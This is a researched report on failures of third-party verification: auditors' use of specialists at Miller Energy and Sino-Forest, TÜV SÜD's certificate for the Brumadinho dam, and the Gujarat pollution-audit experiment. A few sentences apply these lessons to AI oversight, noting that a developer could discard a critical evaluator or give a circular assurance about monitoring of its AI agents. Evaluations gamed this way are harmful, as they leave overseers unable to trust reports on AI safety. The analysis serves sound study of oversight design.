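Carlton Vogt, a partner at the accounting firm Sherb & Co., led the first audit. In December 2009 he told Miller's management that its accounting staff was deficient, that Boyd cut too many corners and that nobody was looking closely at Hall's estimates. His team then did little to check the cost estimates beyond asking about them.

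The team looked at the engineers' qualifications in petroleum engineering and tested some of the data behind the report, but the SEC faulted Vogt for not testing the items that mattered most, including operating costs, the discount rate and the missing markdown for uncertain reserves. To support the $368 million, he kept only one page of the reserve report in his files, and that page included the disclaimer about fair market value.

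KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, took over the audit in 2011 and also issued a clean opinion. By then the valuation was more than a year old and another auditor had approved it, but it was still a PV-10 figure, not fair value. The SEC (2017) charged that KPMG and its partner John Riordan had failed to properly assess the risks. KPMG agreed to pay more than $6.2 million. Both KPMG and Riordan settled on the day the SEC opened the case, so neither contested the charges at a hearing.

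### Who owned Sino-Forest's trees

Sino-Forest bought trees in China and sold many of them while they were still standing. At the end of 2010 it reported timber worth US$3.1 billion, about 80% of it held through subsidiaries in the British Virgin Islands. Those subsidiaries put what their customers owed them directly toward the next purchase of timber instead of paying cash, so an auditor had no bank transfers to trace.

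Sino-Forest engaged Pöyry, an international forestry consulting firm, to value its forests. The company announced the result in a press release as what it called an independent valuation, saying Pöyry had valued 491,000 hectares at about US$2.3 billion as of the end of 2009. According to Sino-Forest's *Forest Valuation Report Discussion Call* (2011), the finance chief, David Horsley, told investors on a June 1, 2011 call that plantations under management had grown by 54% to about 788,000 hectares. The next day an outside analyst publicly accused the company of fraud, and the shares collapsed.

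Pöyry's valuations started from Sino-Forest's list of forests. Pöyry (2008) wrote that it had not had a chance to see any of the contracts for cutting rights or forest purchases. Legal matters were outside its scope, and it assumed that Sino-Forest owned the forests shown in its data. Pöyry (2009) repeated the assumption and noted that the areas, species, ages and locations came from Sino-Forest. Both reports were for the client's exclusive use.

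For one of its later valuations, Pöyry (2011) chose sites in Jiangxi province and inspected the trees there in January 2011. It assumed that these forests showed the full range of conditions for the species it saw. An inspection like this can support an estimate of how much timber a hectare holds, but it can't establish who owns the trees.

### What Ernst & Young checked

Ernst & Young audited Sino-Forest's financial statements for 2007 through 2010. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Settlement Agreement Between Staff of the Commission and Ernst & Young LLP* (2014) contains the fullest account of what the auditors did, but it is the regulator's version, which Ernst & Young neither admitted nor denied.

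The auditors compared every timber purchase with its contract, a survey report and a confirmation from a forestry bureau. But each contract referred to four appendices, and the auditors received only two. The missing two were a letter from villagers authorising the seller to sell the timber and a certificate reflecting the government's register of ownership. The auditors did not ask why these were unavailable, and the documents they did receive gave no clear location for the trees.

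At Ernst & Young's request, Sino-Forest also got a legal opinion from Jingtian & Gongcheng, its own law firm in China. The lawyers wrote that the forestry bureau confirmations were valid evidence of ownership until new certificates became available. They disclosed that they had not reviewed the villagers' letters or the certificates. Chinese authorities had predicted in 2002 that the new certificates would start to appear in about 2004, and the lawyers did not explain why none had appeared by 2008. Ernst & Young relied on the opinion for three more years without requiring an update.

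To check that the trees existed, the auditors joined Pöyry on at least one site visit for each year's audit and watched its staff measure trees. The auditors did not help choose the plantations, locate them or count anything. They also never told Pöyry that they planned to use its valuations as evidence that the timber existed.

At least one of the auditors saw the problem. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Statement of Allegations* (2012) quotes an internal email in which an auditor asked how the team knew that the trees belonged to Sino-Forest. A colleague replied that "they could show us trees anywhere and we would not know the difference." The 2014 settlement's account of the Sino-Forest audits omits this exchange, along with the earlier allegation by the regulator's staff that several senior partners could not read Chinese and that the firm had not had the contracts translated.

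Ernst & Young denied the allegations in 2012. According to CBS News, the firm said it had done extensive work to verify the ownership and existence of the timber. Two years later it agreed to pay $8 million to end the regulator's case, which also covered its audits of Zungui, a Chinese shoe company. It had already paid $119 million to settle investors' lawsuits over the two companies. The regulator's staff found no evidence that the auditors had been dishonest.

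After the fraud accusation, a committee of Sino-Forest's directors investigated the company. It confirmed registered title to only 17.9% of the company's standing timber as of the end of 2010. It found contractual or other rights to another 81.3%, so the missing title did not prove that the rest of the timber didn't exist. But the committee could not establish exactly where the trees were, and it stopped work in January 2012.

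In the Ontario Securities Commission's *Reasons and Decision* (2017), a tribunal panel ruled that Sino-Forest and four executives had defrauded investors by overstating timber assets and revenue, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Sino-Forest defrauded investors and misled investigators, OSC rules* (2017). The panel dismissed the fraud allegation against a fifth executive, Simon Yeung, but found that he had misled investigators.

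Ernst & Young can fairly argue that executives who falsify documents may fool a careful auditor. The regulator's staff had accused the executives of hiding false contracts from the firm, and acknowledged that auditors are less likely to catch an elaborate fraud, especially when several people collude. But the auditors still needed an explanation for the missing documents. If they had pressed for the ownership certificates and failed to get them, they would have had a reason to withhold a clean opinion, whether or not they suspected fraud.

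### Which check failed

The audit rules call for much the same checks in both cases, and the specialists' professional skill was not the main problem in either.

| Check | Miller Energy's reserve report | Sino-Forest's timber valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Petroleum engineers with no experience of estimating fair value | Forestry consultants whose skill the regulator's staff did not criticise |
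| Objectivity | Miller chose the firm after another refused to value its largest field | Sino-Forest engaged the firm |
| Purpose of the work | Supplementary disclosures to investors | Sino-Forest's own valuation purposes |
| Company's data | Hall's cost estimates, which the auditor hardly tested | Sino-Forest's list of forests, without an independent check of ownership |
| Method | PV-10, which does not measure fair value | Timber valuation, which does not establish ownership |
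| Restrictions in the report | No estimate of fair market value | Title assumed and contracts not seen |
| Other evidence | A purchase price below $5 million | No ownership certificates |

The decisive failure in the Miller audit was in the check on method. The auditor never established that the engineers' calculation was suitable for measuring fair value, which is what Miller used it for. Better cost figures would have made the PV-10 more accurate, but it still would not have been fair value.

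The false costs may have done more damage, though the SEC's order isn't entirely clear on this. It puts the effect of the low cost estimates at tens of millions of dollars, but it also attributes Redoubt Shoal's positive cash flow, and so most of a $291 million valuation, primarily to those estimates. Either way, testing the costs would have taken some work, while the disclaimer was already in Vogt's files.

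For Sino-Forest, the check on the company's data failed. Sino-Forest told Pöyry which forests to value, and Ernst & Young then confirmed that those forests matched Sino-Forest's accounting records in total. Because the company had supplied both the list of forests and the records, they were almost certain to match. The comparison could catch a copying mistake, but it could not show that Sino-Forest owned any of the timber.

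### Using a finding for the wrong question

Miller's mistake was to treat PV-10 as a price. PV-10 is a sound way for investors to compare oil companies, and nothing was wrong with asking engineers to calculate it.

The specialist, Pöyry, valued Sino-Forest's forests on the assumption that the company owned them, which was the fact that most needed checking. An auditor who uses that valuation as evidence of ownership is reasoning in a circle, however well Pöyry measured the trees. An AI evaluator does the same if it accepts a developer's assurance that monitoring covers all of the company's internal AI agents and then cites that monitoring as evidence that the agents are safe.

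In both cases, outside documents also repeated the company's own information. An engineering report included Hall's cost figures, an insurance broker passed on Miller's equipment values, and a consultant based a valuation on Sino-Forest's list of forests. The documents looked like several sources in agreement, but in each case the facts that mattered came only from the company.

An overseer can look for this by asking where each important fact in a report originally came from. Pöyry had already named Sino-Forest as the source of its data, and the petroleum engineers would presumably have named Hall if Boyd or Vogt had asked.

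Pöyry's reports could still have helped an auditor value the timber on a plantation, if the auditor had independently confirmed that Sino-Forest owned the plantation.

### How often auditors make these mistakes

Two failures can't show how common the problem is, but the PCAOB reported in its 2018 release that its inspectors had repeatedly found auditors using the work of companies' specialists without doing the required checks. Some auditors had not evaluated the specialist's qualifications, while others had not understood the methods or had not tested the company's data.

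Inspectors found problems more often when auditors used their own specialists. Some auditors had not agreed with the specialist on who was responsible for what, and some had not adequately evaluated the specialist's finished work. Others had not considered evidence from the specialist that contradicted the company's figures.

Ernst & Young's audits of Zungui show how such a warning can disappear. The auditors worried that the company might have invented some of its distributors, so they hired a Hong Kong business intelligence firm to investigate the ten largest. The firm confirmed that the distributors were registered, but it could not contact the fourth largest. It found that five had bought less stock in total than Zungui claimed to have sold them. Of the nine distributors whose brands it could identify, eight did not mention selling Zungui's.

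According to the Ontario Securities Commission, Ernst & Young concluded that the reports had established the distributors' existence. Ernst & Young relied on the reports again in the next audit and noted that they had uncovered "nothing unusual." The specialist's reports gave the auditors enough information to doubt the sales figures, but the auditors used them only as evidence that the distributors existed.

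The auditors had also written to distributors and suppliers to confirm what they owed or were owed. They took the addresses from Zungui, and some were incomplete. Of 159 letters in the first audit, 158 came back, nearly all signed within a week and all agreeing exactly with Zungui's figures. The regulator's staff thought that results this good should have made the auditors suspicious. As with Sino-Forest, Ernst & Young settled without admitting or denying this account. The irregularities came to light because Ernst & Young itself raised concerns during its 2011 audit, after changing how it confirmed bank balances.

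The PCAOB's release cites ten enforcement orders from 2006 to 2018, two of them concerning Miller Energy, as examples of auditors allegedly breaking the rules on specialists. Seven of the orders date from 2015 or later, which the PCAOB took as a sign that the problem persisted, but a regulator can also bring more cases because it is looking harder. Neither the orders nor a list of typical inspection findings shows in what share of all audits reliance on a specialist goes wrong.

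The PCAOB reported that even before the new rules, inspectors were finding fewer failures in how some audit firms used their own specialists. Some firms had begun talking to their specialists earlier and more often, which may have helped. Inspectors saw no similar change in how auditors used companies' specialists, the role Miller's engineers and Pöyry had played.

The tighter US rules did not end the problem. In February 2025, more than four years after the rules began to apply, PCAOB inspection staff issued a paper on specialists that included common deficiencies from recent inspections. The paper also suggests how Miller's auditors might have set their priorities. The staff explain that an auditor may need less evidence from any one reserve engineer when several qualified engineers, free of significant influence from the company, have studied different properties of similar risk. Miller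 had only one report, based on one manager's costs, and a single field accounted for 79% of the value.

### Whether tighter rules are worth their cost

The PCAOB received 35 comment letters on its 2017 reform proposal. Commenters generally supported the aim of better audits, but some wanted changes to requirements that they thought were unlikely to improve quality. Their concern is reasonable, because documenting harmless assumptions leaves auditors less time to examine the dangerous ones.

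The costs also fall unevenly. Many large firms employed their own specialists and evaluated the methods and assumptions of companies' specialists before the rules required it. Smaller firms were more likely to use a company's specialist without hiring their own. They typically checked the specialist's competence and ties to the company by asking the specialist, sometimes with a questionnaire. A duty to evaluate the work itself could require these firms to pay for expertise they hadn't needed before.

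Suppose, using invented figures, that extra checking costs $50,000 per audit and catches half of the serious errors. If each error would cost investors $100 million, the checking pays for itself when at least one audit in 1,000 contains such an error. At a small company where an error would cost investors only $5 million, the rate would have to be at least one in 50. A rule that makes sense for a company like Sino-Forest could therefore be wasteful for a much smaller one. The PCAOB partly meets this objection by matching the required effort to the risk. An auditor who doubts a company's specialist may also choose not to use the specialist's work, which saves the cost of testing it but means the auditor must find other evidence.

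Existing rules already covered both Miller and Sino-Forest, which weakens the case they make for new ones. Under the US standard in force in 2010, auditors were supposed to consider whether a specialist's work was appropriate for its intended purpose. Canadian standards also set explicit requirements for relying on a specialist, and the regulator's staff concluded that Ernst & Young had not met them. Better enforcement might have helped more than another standard.

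The old US standard had a weakness. It required auditors to understand a specialist's methods and assumptions, but did not expressly require them to evaluate whether those were appropriate. It treated that as the specialist's responsibility, and auditors would ordinarily use the specialist's findings unless their own procedures made the findings seem unreasonable. An auditor who did few procedures was so unlikely to find a reason to object. Separate rules on fair value required more of Vogt, but a small firm auditing some other kind of estimate could follow the specialist standard without evaluating whether the method made sense.

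## The Brumadinho dam: a stability certificate the regulator accepted

Brazil's mining regulator had less evidence than the auditors of Miller Energy and Sino-Forest, who had the specialists' reports. It relied on a signed declaration from TÜV SÜD Brasil, a subsidiary of the German testing company TÜV SÜD, when it accepted that Dam I, the mining company Vale's dam near the town of Brumadinho, was stable. TÜV SÜD Brasil's engineers signed the last declaration in September 2018, and the dam collapsed on January 25, 2019.

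The dam held back tailings, the wet waste from processing iron ore. In *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019) reconstructed the collapse from video. The slope gave way in less than ten seconds, and about three-quarters of the stored tailings flowed out in under five minutes. The mine's offices and canteen stood directly below.

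The official death toll is 270, the number of homicides listed in the *Recurso Extraordinário*, a court filing by the state prosecutors of Minas Gerais (MPMG). ECCHR's *Factsheet* (2026) puts it at 272 because two of the women who died were pregnant. ECCHR is a human rights group that helped bring a criminal complaint against TÜV SÜD in Germany, so it has taken a side in the dispute.

### A declaration every March and September

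Under the rules in force in 2018, the owner of a dam like this one sent the regulator a declaration of stability twice a year. An outside engineer had to sign the September declaration, but the owner hired the engineer. The engineering report behind the declaration stayed in the dam's safety file, where officials could ask to see it.

Owners were responsible for the safety of their own dams, and according to ECCHR's *Q&A*, the authorities usually stepped in only when a certifier reported a problem. They therefore tended to accept a favourable declaration without asking further questions.

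A regulator with hundreds of dams and few engineers has reason to accept stability certificates, because it can't recalculate the stability of each dam and the person who signs a certificate puts their licence at risk. But this regulator accepted them without any check of its own, even for a dam with a canteen below it.

### A factor of safety of 1.09

A slope's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load pushing it to slide, so a slope with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing.

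The factor of safety that mattered for Dam I was the one for "undrained" conditions, when water trapped between the grains cannot escape quickly enough. Loose, wet tailings can then suddenly lose most of their strength and flow like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction. The recommended minimum factor was 1.3. Potamos, a Brazilian consulting firm, calculated 1.06 in 2017, and TÜV SÜD Brasil calculated 1.09 in 2018.

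At a safety factor of 1.3, the tailings could lose about 23% of their strength before the factor fell to 1.0. At 1.09 they could lose about 8%, and at 1.06 less than 6%. Estimates of the strength of buried mining waste can easily be wrong by more than that. The two firms got nearly the same result, far below the minimum, but TÜV SÜD Brasil still signed the stability certificate.

After the collapse, Robertson and colleagues reached much the same view of the dam, calling it "marginally stable," meaning close to failure in undrained conditions. The dam was built in ten stages over 37 years and had a steep slope, poor drainage and weak tailings under the upper part. Robertson's panel concluded that slow internal movement and a small loss of strength after heavy rain were together enough to make it collapse.

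Vale disclosed that its outside lawyers had hired the panel and had asked it only about technical causes. The report is therefore no guide to who was to blame. Its engineering findings seem trustworthy, since its account of a badly drained, overloaded dam was unfavourable to Vale.

The panel also found that the dam had given no visible warning. Radar, instruments inside the dam and a drone flight seven days before the collapse showed nothing alarming. An inspector visiting that week would probably have been reassured. The low factor of safety in the engineers' calculations was a much better warning.

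### How Vale got its signature

This history comes mainly from prosecutors and official investigators, and no criminal court has yet ruled on their case.

Potamos and TÜV SÜD Brasil were working together on Vale's dams when Potamos produced its figure of 1.06. A Potamos consultant testified that a professor then presented an alternative method of interpreting the factor of safety. Her testimony is quoted in slides that a Vale consultant presented to an inquiry by the lower house of Congress, the Câmara dos Deputados. According to prosecutors, Vale gave the dam's next full safety review to TÜV SÜD Brasil instead of Potamos.

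In May 2018 Makoto Namba, an engineer at TÜV SÜD Brasil, sent colleagues an email that investigators later obtained. He expected the dam's safety factor to fall short of 1.3, which meant that, strictly speaking, they could not sign a declaration of its stability. He also expected Vale to pressure them and ask whether they would sign anyway. TÜV SÜD Brasil signed a declaration in June.

The next declaration was due in September. Another engineering firm, Tractebel, had been doing the regular inspections but declined to sign. Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam* reports that the prosecutors alleged Vale then dismissed the firm. Vale turned again to TÜV SÜD Brasil, which signed.

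Prosecutors allege that Vale executives pressured Namba to sign, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Internal emails suggest that his colleagues feared losing Vale's other business if they refused, ECCHR writes, and investigators found that TÜV SÜD Brasil relaxed its own standard so that the dam would pass.

The engineers may have told themselves that the dam would soon be safer. They had pointed out defects to Vale, and in early 2018 Vale began drilling deep drains to lower the water level. It installed fourteen, but stopped after an incident while drilling the fifteenth. TÜV SÜD Brasil signed its September declaration after the main reason to expect an improvement had gone.

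### What the engineers' skill was worth

Nothing in this history suggests that the engineers were incompetent. They calculated a low factor of safety, and Namba's email shows that he understood what it meant. A regulator who had checked their licences and experience would have found nothing wrong. Their competence improved the calculation but had little influence on whether the regulator would hear the result. It may even have done harm, because a skilled engineer can make a more respectable case than a novice for a lower threshold.

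Objectivity was the first check to fail. Vale chose the firm, paid it, gave it other work and could replace it. A company that can replace its evaluator can mislead a regulator even when every evaluator is honest, though discussions of conflicts of interest focus mostly on payment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a dam is below standard and that any competent firm has a 20% chance of mistakenly judging it acceptable. An owner who must use one firm has a 20% chance of getting a certificate. If the owner can go from firm to firm until one agrees, the chance rises to 49% with three firms and 67% with five. The owner keeps the one favourable opinion and discards the rest, so the chance rises even though no firm has given in to pressure. A regulator who sees only the favourable opinion will greatly overestimate its strength as evidence.

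TÜV SÜD Brasil was apparently also under pressure. Anyone there who knew what had happened to Potamos could guess what would happen if the firm refused to certify the dam. An AI developer would create the same two problems if it could drop a critical evaluator before release and publish only the successor's report.

The declaration also failed the test of scope. It reduced dozens of pages of engineering to a statement that the dam was stable, and omitted the safety factor of 1.09, the recommended minimum and Tractebel's refusal. The regulator needed to know how large the safety margin was, because there was a canteen full of people below the dam, but the declaration would have looked the same if the factor had been 1.6.

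The regulator was therefore not justified in relying on the certificate for a dam with so many people below it. Its officials did not know about the refusals, which makes their mistake easier to understand, but under the system they ran, they would not normally have found out.

### What the companies say and what the courts have decided

Vale had been told that the dam's factor of safety was below the minimum of 1.3, but it at first presented the collapse as an accident that nobody could have foreseen. That account has some support, because there were no visible warning signs and a low factor of safety doesn't predict when a dam will fail. A dam at 1.09 might stand for years. Engineers set a minimum precisely because they can't predict the date.

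TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and maintains that its declarations were lawful. The best argument for its position is that 1.3 was a recommended figure and that, at 1.09, the calculated strength exceeded the load. Namba's email weakens this argument because he treated 1.3 as the minimum for signing. According to CGU, Brazil's federal comptroller, he and a colleague, André Yassuda, invoked their right to silence instead of giving it live testimony, so investigators have not been able to test their account fully.

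Officials have gone further than the criminal courts. The comptroller's commission concluded that two TÜV SÜD companies should be held administratively liable for certifying an unsafe dam. The companies asked for reconsideration, but CGU (2024) found the proceeding sound. The comptroller's legal opinion, CGU (2022), describes how staff at both Vale and TÜV SÜD used the declarations to hide the dam's critical state. According to ECCHR, the Brazilian engineers among the defendants have lost their licences, and Vale is appealing a fine of 86 million reais for failing to monitor its facilities.

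In the United States, the SEC (2022) accused Vale of manipulating safety audits from 2016 onwards and misleading investors. Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022) reported that Vale denied the accusations. The case ended in March 2023 with a payment of $55.9 million, according to NYU Law.

Nobody has been convicted in Brazil. State prosecutors charged sixteen people and two companies in early 2020. The main charge against the individuals was intentional homicide, on the theory that they had knowingly accepted the risk of deaths. The courts then took almost three years to decide that the case belonged in the federal system, and hearings began in February 2026. In April the Superior Court of Justice reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, MPF (2026) reported. In June it took up a request by three TÜV SÜD engineers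 and one Vale engineer to end the proceedings, according to Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*. The trial court's July schedule, published by TRF6 (2026), still listed TÜV SÜD's engineers among the defendants, and the last defendant is not due to be heard until September 2027.

German courts have not decided who is liable either. More than 1,400 claimants are seeking 3.2 billion reais from TÜV SÜD in Munich, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case moves forward* (2026), a statement by their lawyers. The firm also reported that, after three days of hearings in May 2026, the court decided to examine the company's liability further with expert and witness evidence. Nascimento (2026) reported on December 1, in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*, that the engineers who certified the dam are to testify there. As of May, Munich prosecutors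 had not decided whether to bring criminal charges, and ECCHR worries that a ten-year time limit is approaching.

### Stricter rules, but the same client

Brazil changed its rules on dams more than its rules on certifiers. Minas Gerais banned dams of this design within weeks of the collapse, and a federal law did the same in 2020 and set fines of up to 1 billion reais. The mining agency also prohibited offices and canteens just below dams, which would have saved many lives at Brumadinho even with a worthless certificate.

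The agency also made 1.3 the minimum safety factor for undrained conditions. An engineer under pressure can no longer choose a lower threshold, but still chooses the strength estimates that go into the calculation.

Safety auditors in Minas Gerais now need advance accreditation from the state. Accreditation can keep out the unqualified, but Potamos, Tractebel and TÜV SÜD Brasil would presumably all have qualified. The owner still pays the auditor, and can still choose among accredited firms and replace one with another. ECCHR wrote in February 2026 that companies in high-risk industries such as mining usually hire their certifiers directly, but it was too pessimistic in calling the conflict of interest unavoidable. A regulator could assign the auditor and pay from a common fund, an arrangement that researchers have tested in India.

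The certifiers' behaviour changed for a time. In the first round of declarations after the collapse, the mining agency shut down dozens of dams whose owners could not produce a favourable declaration. Owners still chose and paid the engineers, but the engineers had just seen colleagues arrested. Fear of prosecution may therefore partly substitute for independence, though probably less each year if the trials continue at their present speed.

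### What the regulator could have asked

The regulator could have learned most of what it needed without an engineer. It could have asked the owner, on a form sent with each declaration, to name every firm that had assessed the dam in the previous two years and to state whether any had declined to sign. An official could then have called Potamos and Tractebel.

Financial regulators already have a similar rule. When a company listed in the United States changes its auditor, it must publicly report certain disagreements with the old auditor and ask that auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. Such a rule protects a firm that might otherwise keep quiet out of loyalty to a client or fear of a confidentiality clause.

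The form could also have included fields for the calculated factor of safety in undrained conditions, the minimum the engineer had applied, and the source of that minimum. Even someone without engineering training could have seen that the calculated factor, 1.09, was less than 1.3. A question about the certifier's other contracts with the owner would have shown how much the firm stood to lose by refusing.

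Vale might have lied on the form, but the engineers would have had to lie about a specific number, and two other firms knew enough to contradict them. The regulator could have reserved its few specialists for dams where a firm had refused to sign, the safety factor was below the minimum, or people worked directly below, all of which were true of Dam I.

An early warning might not have saved the dam, but officials could still have ordered Vale to close the canteen and move people out of the path of the mud. Vale had stopped adding tailings in 2016, so an order to stop using the dam would have changed little, and draining it was slow and risky.

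## The Gujarat experiment: changing who picks and pays the auditor

Nobody can tell from one dam how often auditors give in to the companies that hire them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that measured this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired outside firms to audit their pollution. Four economists ran the experiment with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. About half of the factories could no longer choose or pay their auditor.

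### Auditors the factories hired

In 1995 farmers took the state government to court for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court then ordered the most polluting kinds of factory to submit an outside audit every year, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Each factory chose and paid its audit firm. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent their report to the factory and the state pollution control board.

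The court added safeguards. Members of an audit team needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the board had to recertify each team every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing an inaccurate report. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of audit systems in other industries as models for AI, found accreditation schemes in every case where the audited company chose and paid the auditor. Gujarat's audits were unreliable even though it had such a scheme.

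Audit prices were too low for auditors to have taken all the required measurements. Factories under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000. The board could have noticed this by comparing a few invoices with a laboratory's price list.

Officials at the board distrusted the audits and mostly gave them only a formal review. Hardik Shah, a senior official there, said in a Harvard teaching case (HKS Case Program, 2016) that he and his colleagues had a gut feeling about some auditors "but we had no proof." A group of factory owners sued in 2005 to end the audits, complaining that the board never did anything with them, and lost in 2010. The board's distrust kept it from relying on bad reports, but it was still responsible for about 20,000 factories and had little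 other information about them.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, in Gujarat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor it had to use, so factories could no longer look for a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one.

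The auditor's fee came from a central pool that the researchers had raised. They set it at a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor found, which was enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.

Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In these "back-checks", the staff measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, typically about ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew that back-checks would happen, but not where.

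In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by the gap between each auditor's readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To find out how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to take true readings at a sample of the factories still in it. They did this near the end of the second year, without telling the auditors. They favoured factories whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the results may not exactly represent all the factories in the old one.

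### 7% reported, 59% found

The widest gap was in particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did.

Auditors also reported particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Auditors seem to have invented readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

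Part of the gap could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. But factories that cleaned up for a visit would not have landed just under the limit so reliably, and the low price of audits also suggests that auditors never took many of the readings they reported.

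Under the old system, about 56% of back-check readings across all the pollutants in the comparison were within the limit, compared with about 84% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues describe the 29-percentage-point difference as the share of audit readings that falsely showed compliance.

### How many passes were false

A regulator who has a pass on the desk needs a slightly different number, which is the share of *passes* that are false. Suppose a share *v* of factories truly violates the limit and auditors report a share *r* as violating, with *r* smaller than *v*. Even if every reported violation is genuine, auditors have caught only *r* of the violators, and the rest have passed:

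False passes, as a share of all factories ≥ *v* − *r*

False passes, as a share of all passes ≥ (*v* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

For particulates under the old system, *v* is 0.59 and *r* is 0.07, so the result is 0.52 ÷ 0.93, or about 56%. Out of every 100 factories, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those were over the limit.

An official who knew the true violation rate would have put the chance that a factory was violating the particulate limit at 59% before reading its audit report. After reading that the factory had passed, the official should still have put the chance at 56% or more. A pass should therefore have lowered the estimate by at most three percentage points, and the board was right not to rely on it.

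The same formula works for individual readings of all the pollutants combined. The figures below for the new system are approximate because they are sums of the study's regression estimates.

| | Truly over the limit (*v*) | Reported over the limit (*r*) | False share of passes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates, old system | 59% | 7% | 56% |
| All pollutants, old system | 44.3% | 15.5% | 34% |
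| All pollutants, new system | 38.5% | 33.1% | 8% |

These figures are minimums, because auditors may have wrongly reported some clean factories as violators. If they did, they caught fewer real violators than *r*, and more of the passes were false. This matters little when auditors report almost no violations, as with particulates under the old system. The 8% for the new system is less reliable, because auditors there reported many more violations and some of those reports could have been mistaken.

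An overseer rarely knows *v* and can't learn it from audit reports alone, however many there are. In Gujarat, it took back-checks to measure what Shah had only suspected.

### More truthful auditors and cleaner water

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 14% in that range.

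Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one. The firms had the same skills under both systems, so competence does not explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves and found that factories under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the measured effect on air pollution was small and could have been chance.

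Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain this, because a factory slightly over the limit risked little if its auditor reported honestly. When the board's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

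Under both systems, about three in ten factories submitted no audit report in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, these included especially dirty factories. An overseer who studied only the submitted reports would have missed them.

### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test each part separately.

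They had reason to think that no part would do much alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and go on inventing readings. Back-checks have less effect if the factory still chooses the auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If the factory no longer chooses the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the cost of the tests, the auditor will skip the tests.

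The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under that system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also seemed to report more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their factories.

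An overseer who wants to copy the results therefore has good evidence only for the whole package. Gujarat itself adopted only part of it. The board approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. Software assigns auditors at random, and the factory pays a fixed fee. J-PAL announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that someone would also double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie reported in 2019 that board officials were still reading the audit reports themselves, and that nobody was repeating the measurements at the factories. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggested a lack of staff or money, or resistance from existing auditors.

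Without back-checks, a factory can still offer its randomly assigned auditor a bribe with little risk that anyone will find out, so the 80% reduction is not a fair estimate of what Gujarat's version achieves.

Cost is probably not a good reason to leave them out. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They call these numbers far from definitive, and the numbers depend on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

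India's national rules on environmental audits, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), also require random assignment. That is hard to reconcile with another clause, which lets auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent," meaning the company under audit. The rules forbid an auditor to have family or financial ties to the company, but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create. India does need outside auditors, since almost half of the technical and other posts at its state pollution boards were vacant.

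### Random checks and chosen ones

The same economists tested whether more inspections by the board itself would be enough. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 960 factories, including the 473 from the audit study. The board doubled its inspections at half of the 960, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

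The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the board chose. Officials had been visiting half of the factories less than once a year and some of the dirtiest as many as ten times. In a simulation using the researchers' model, the inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, which fits what the inspectors found.

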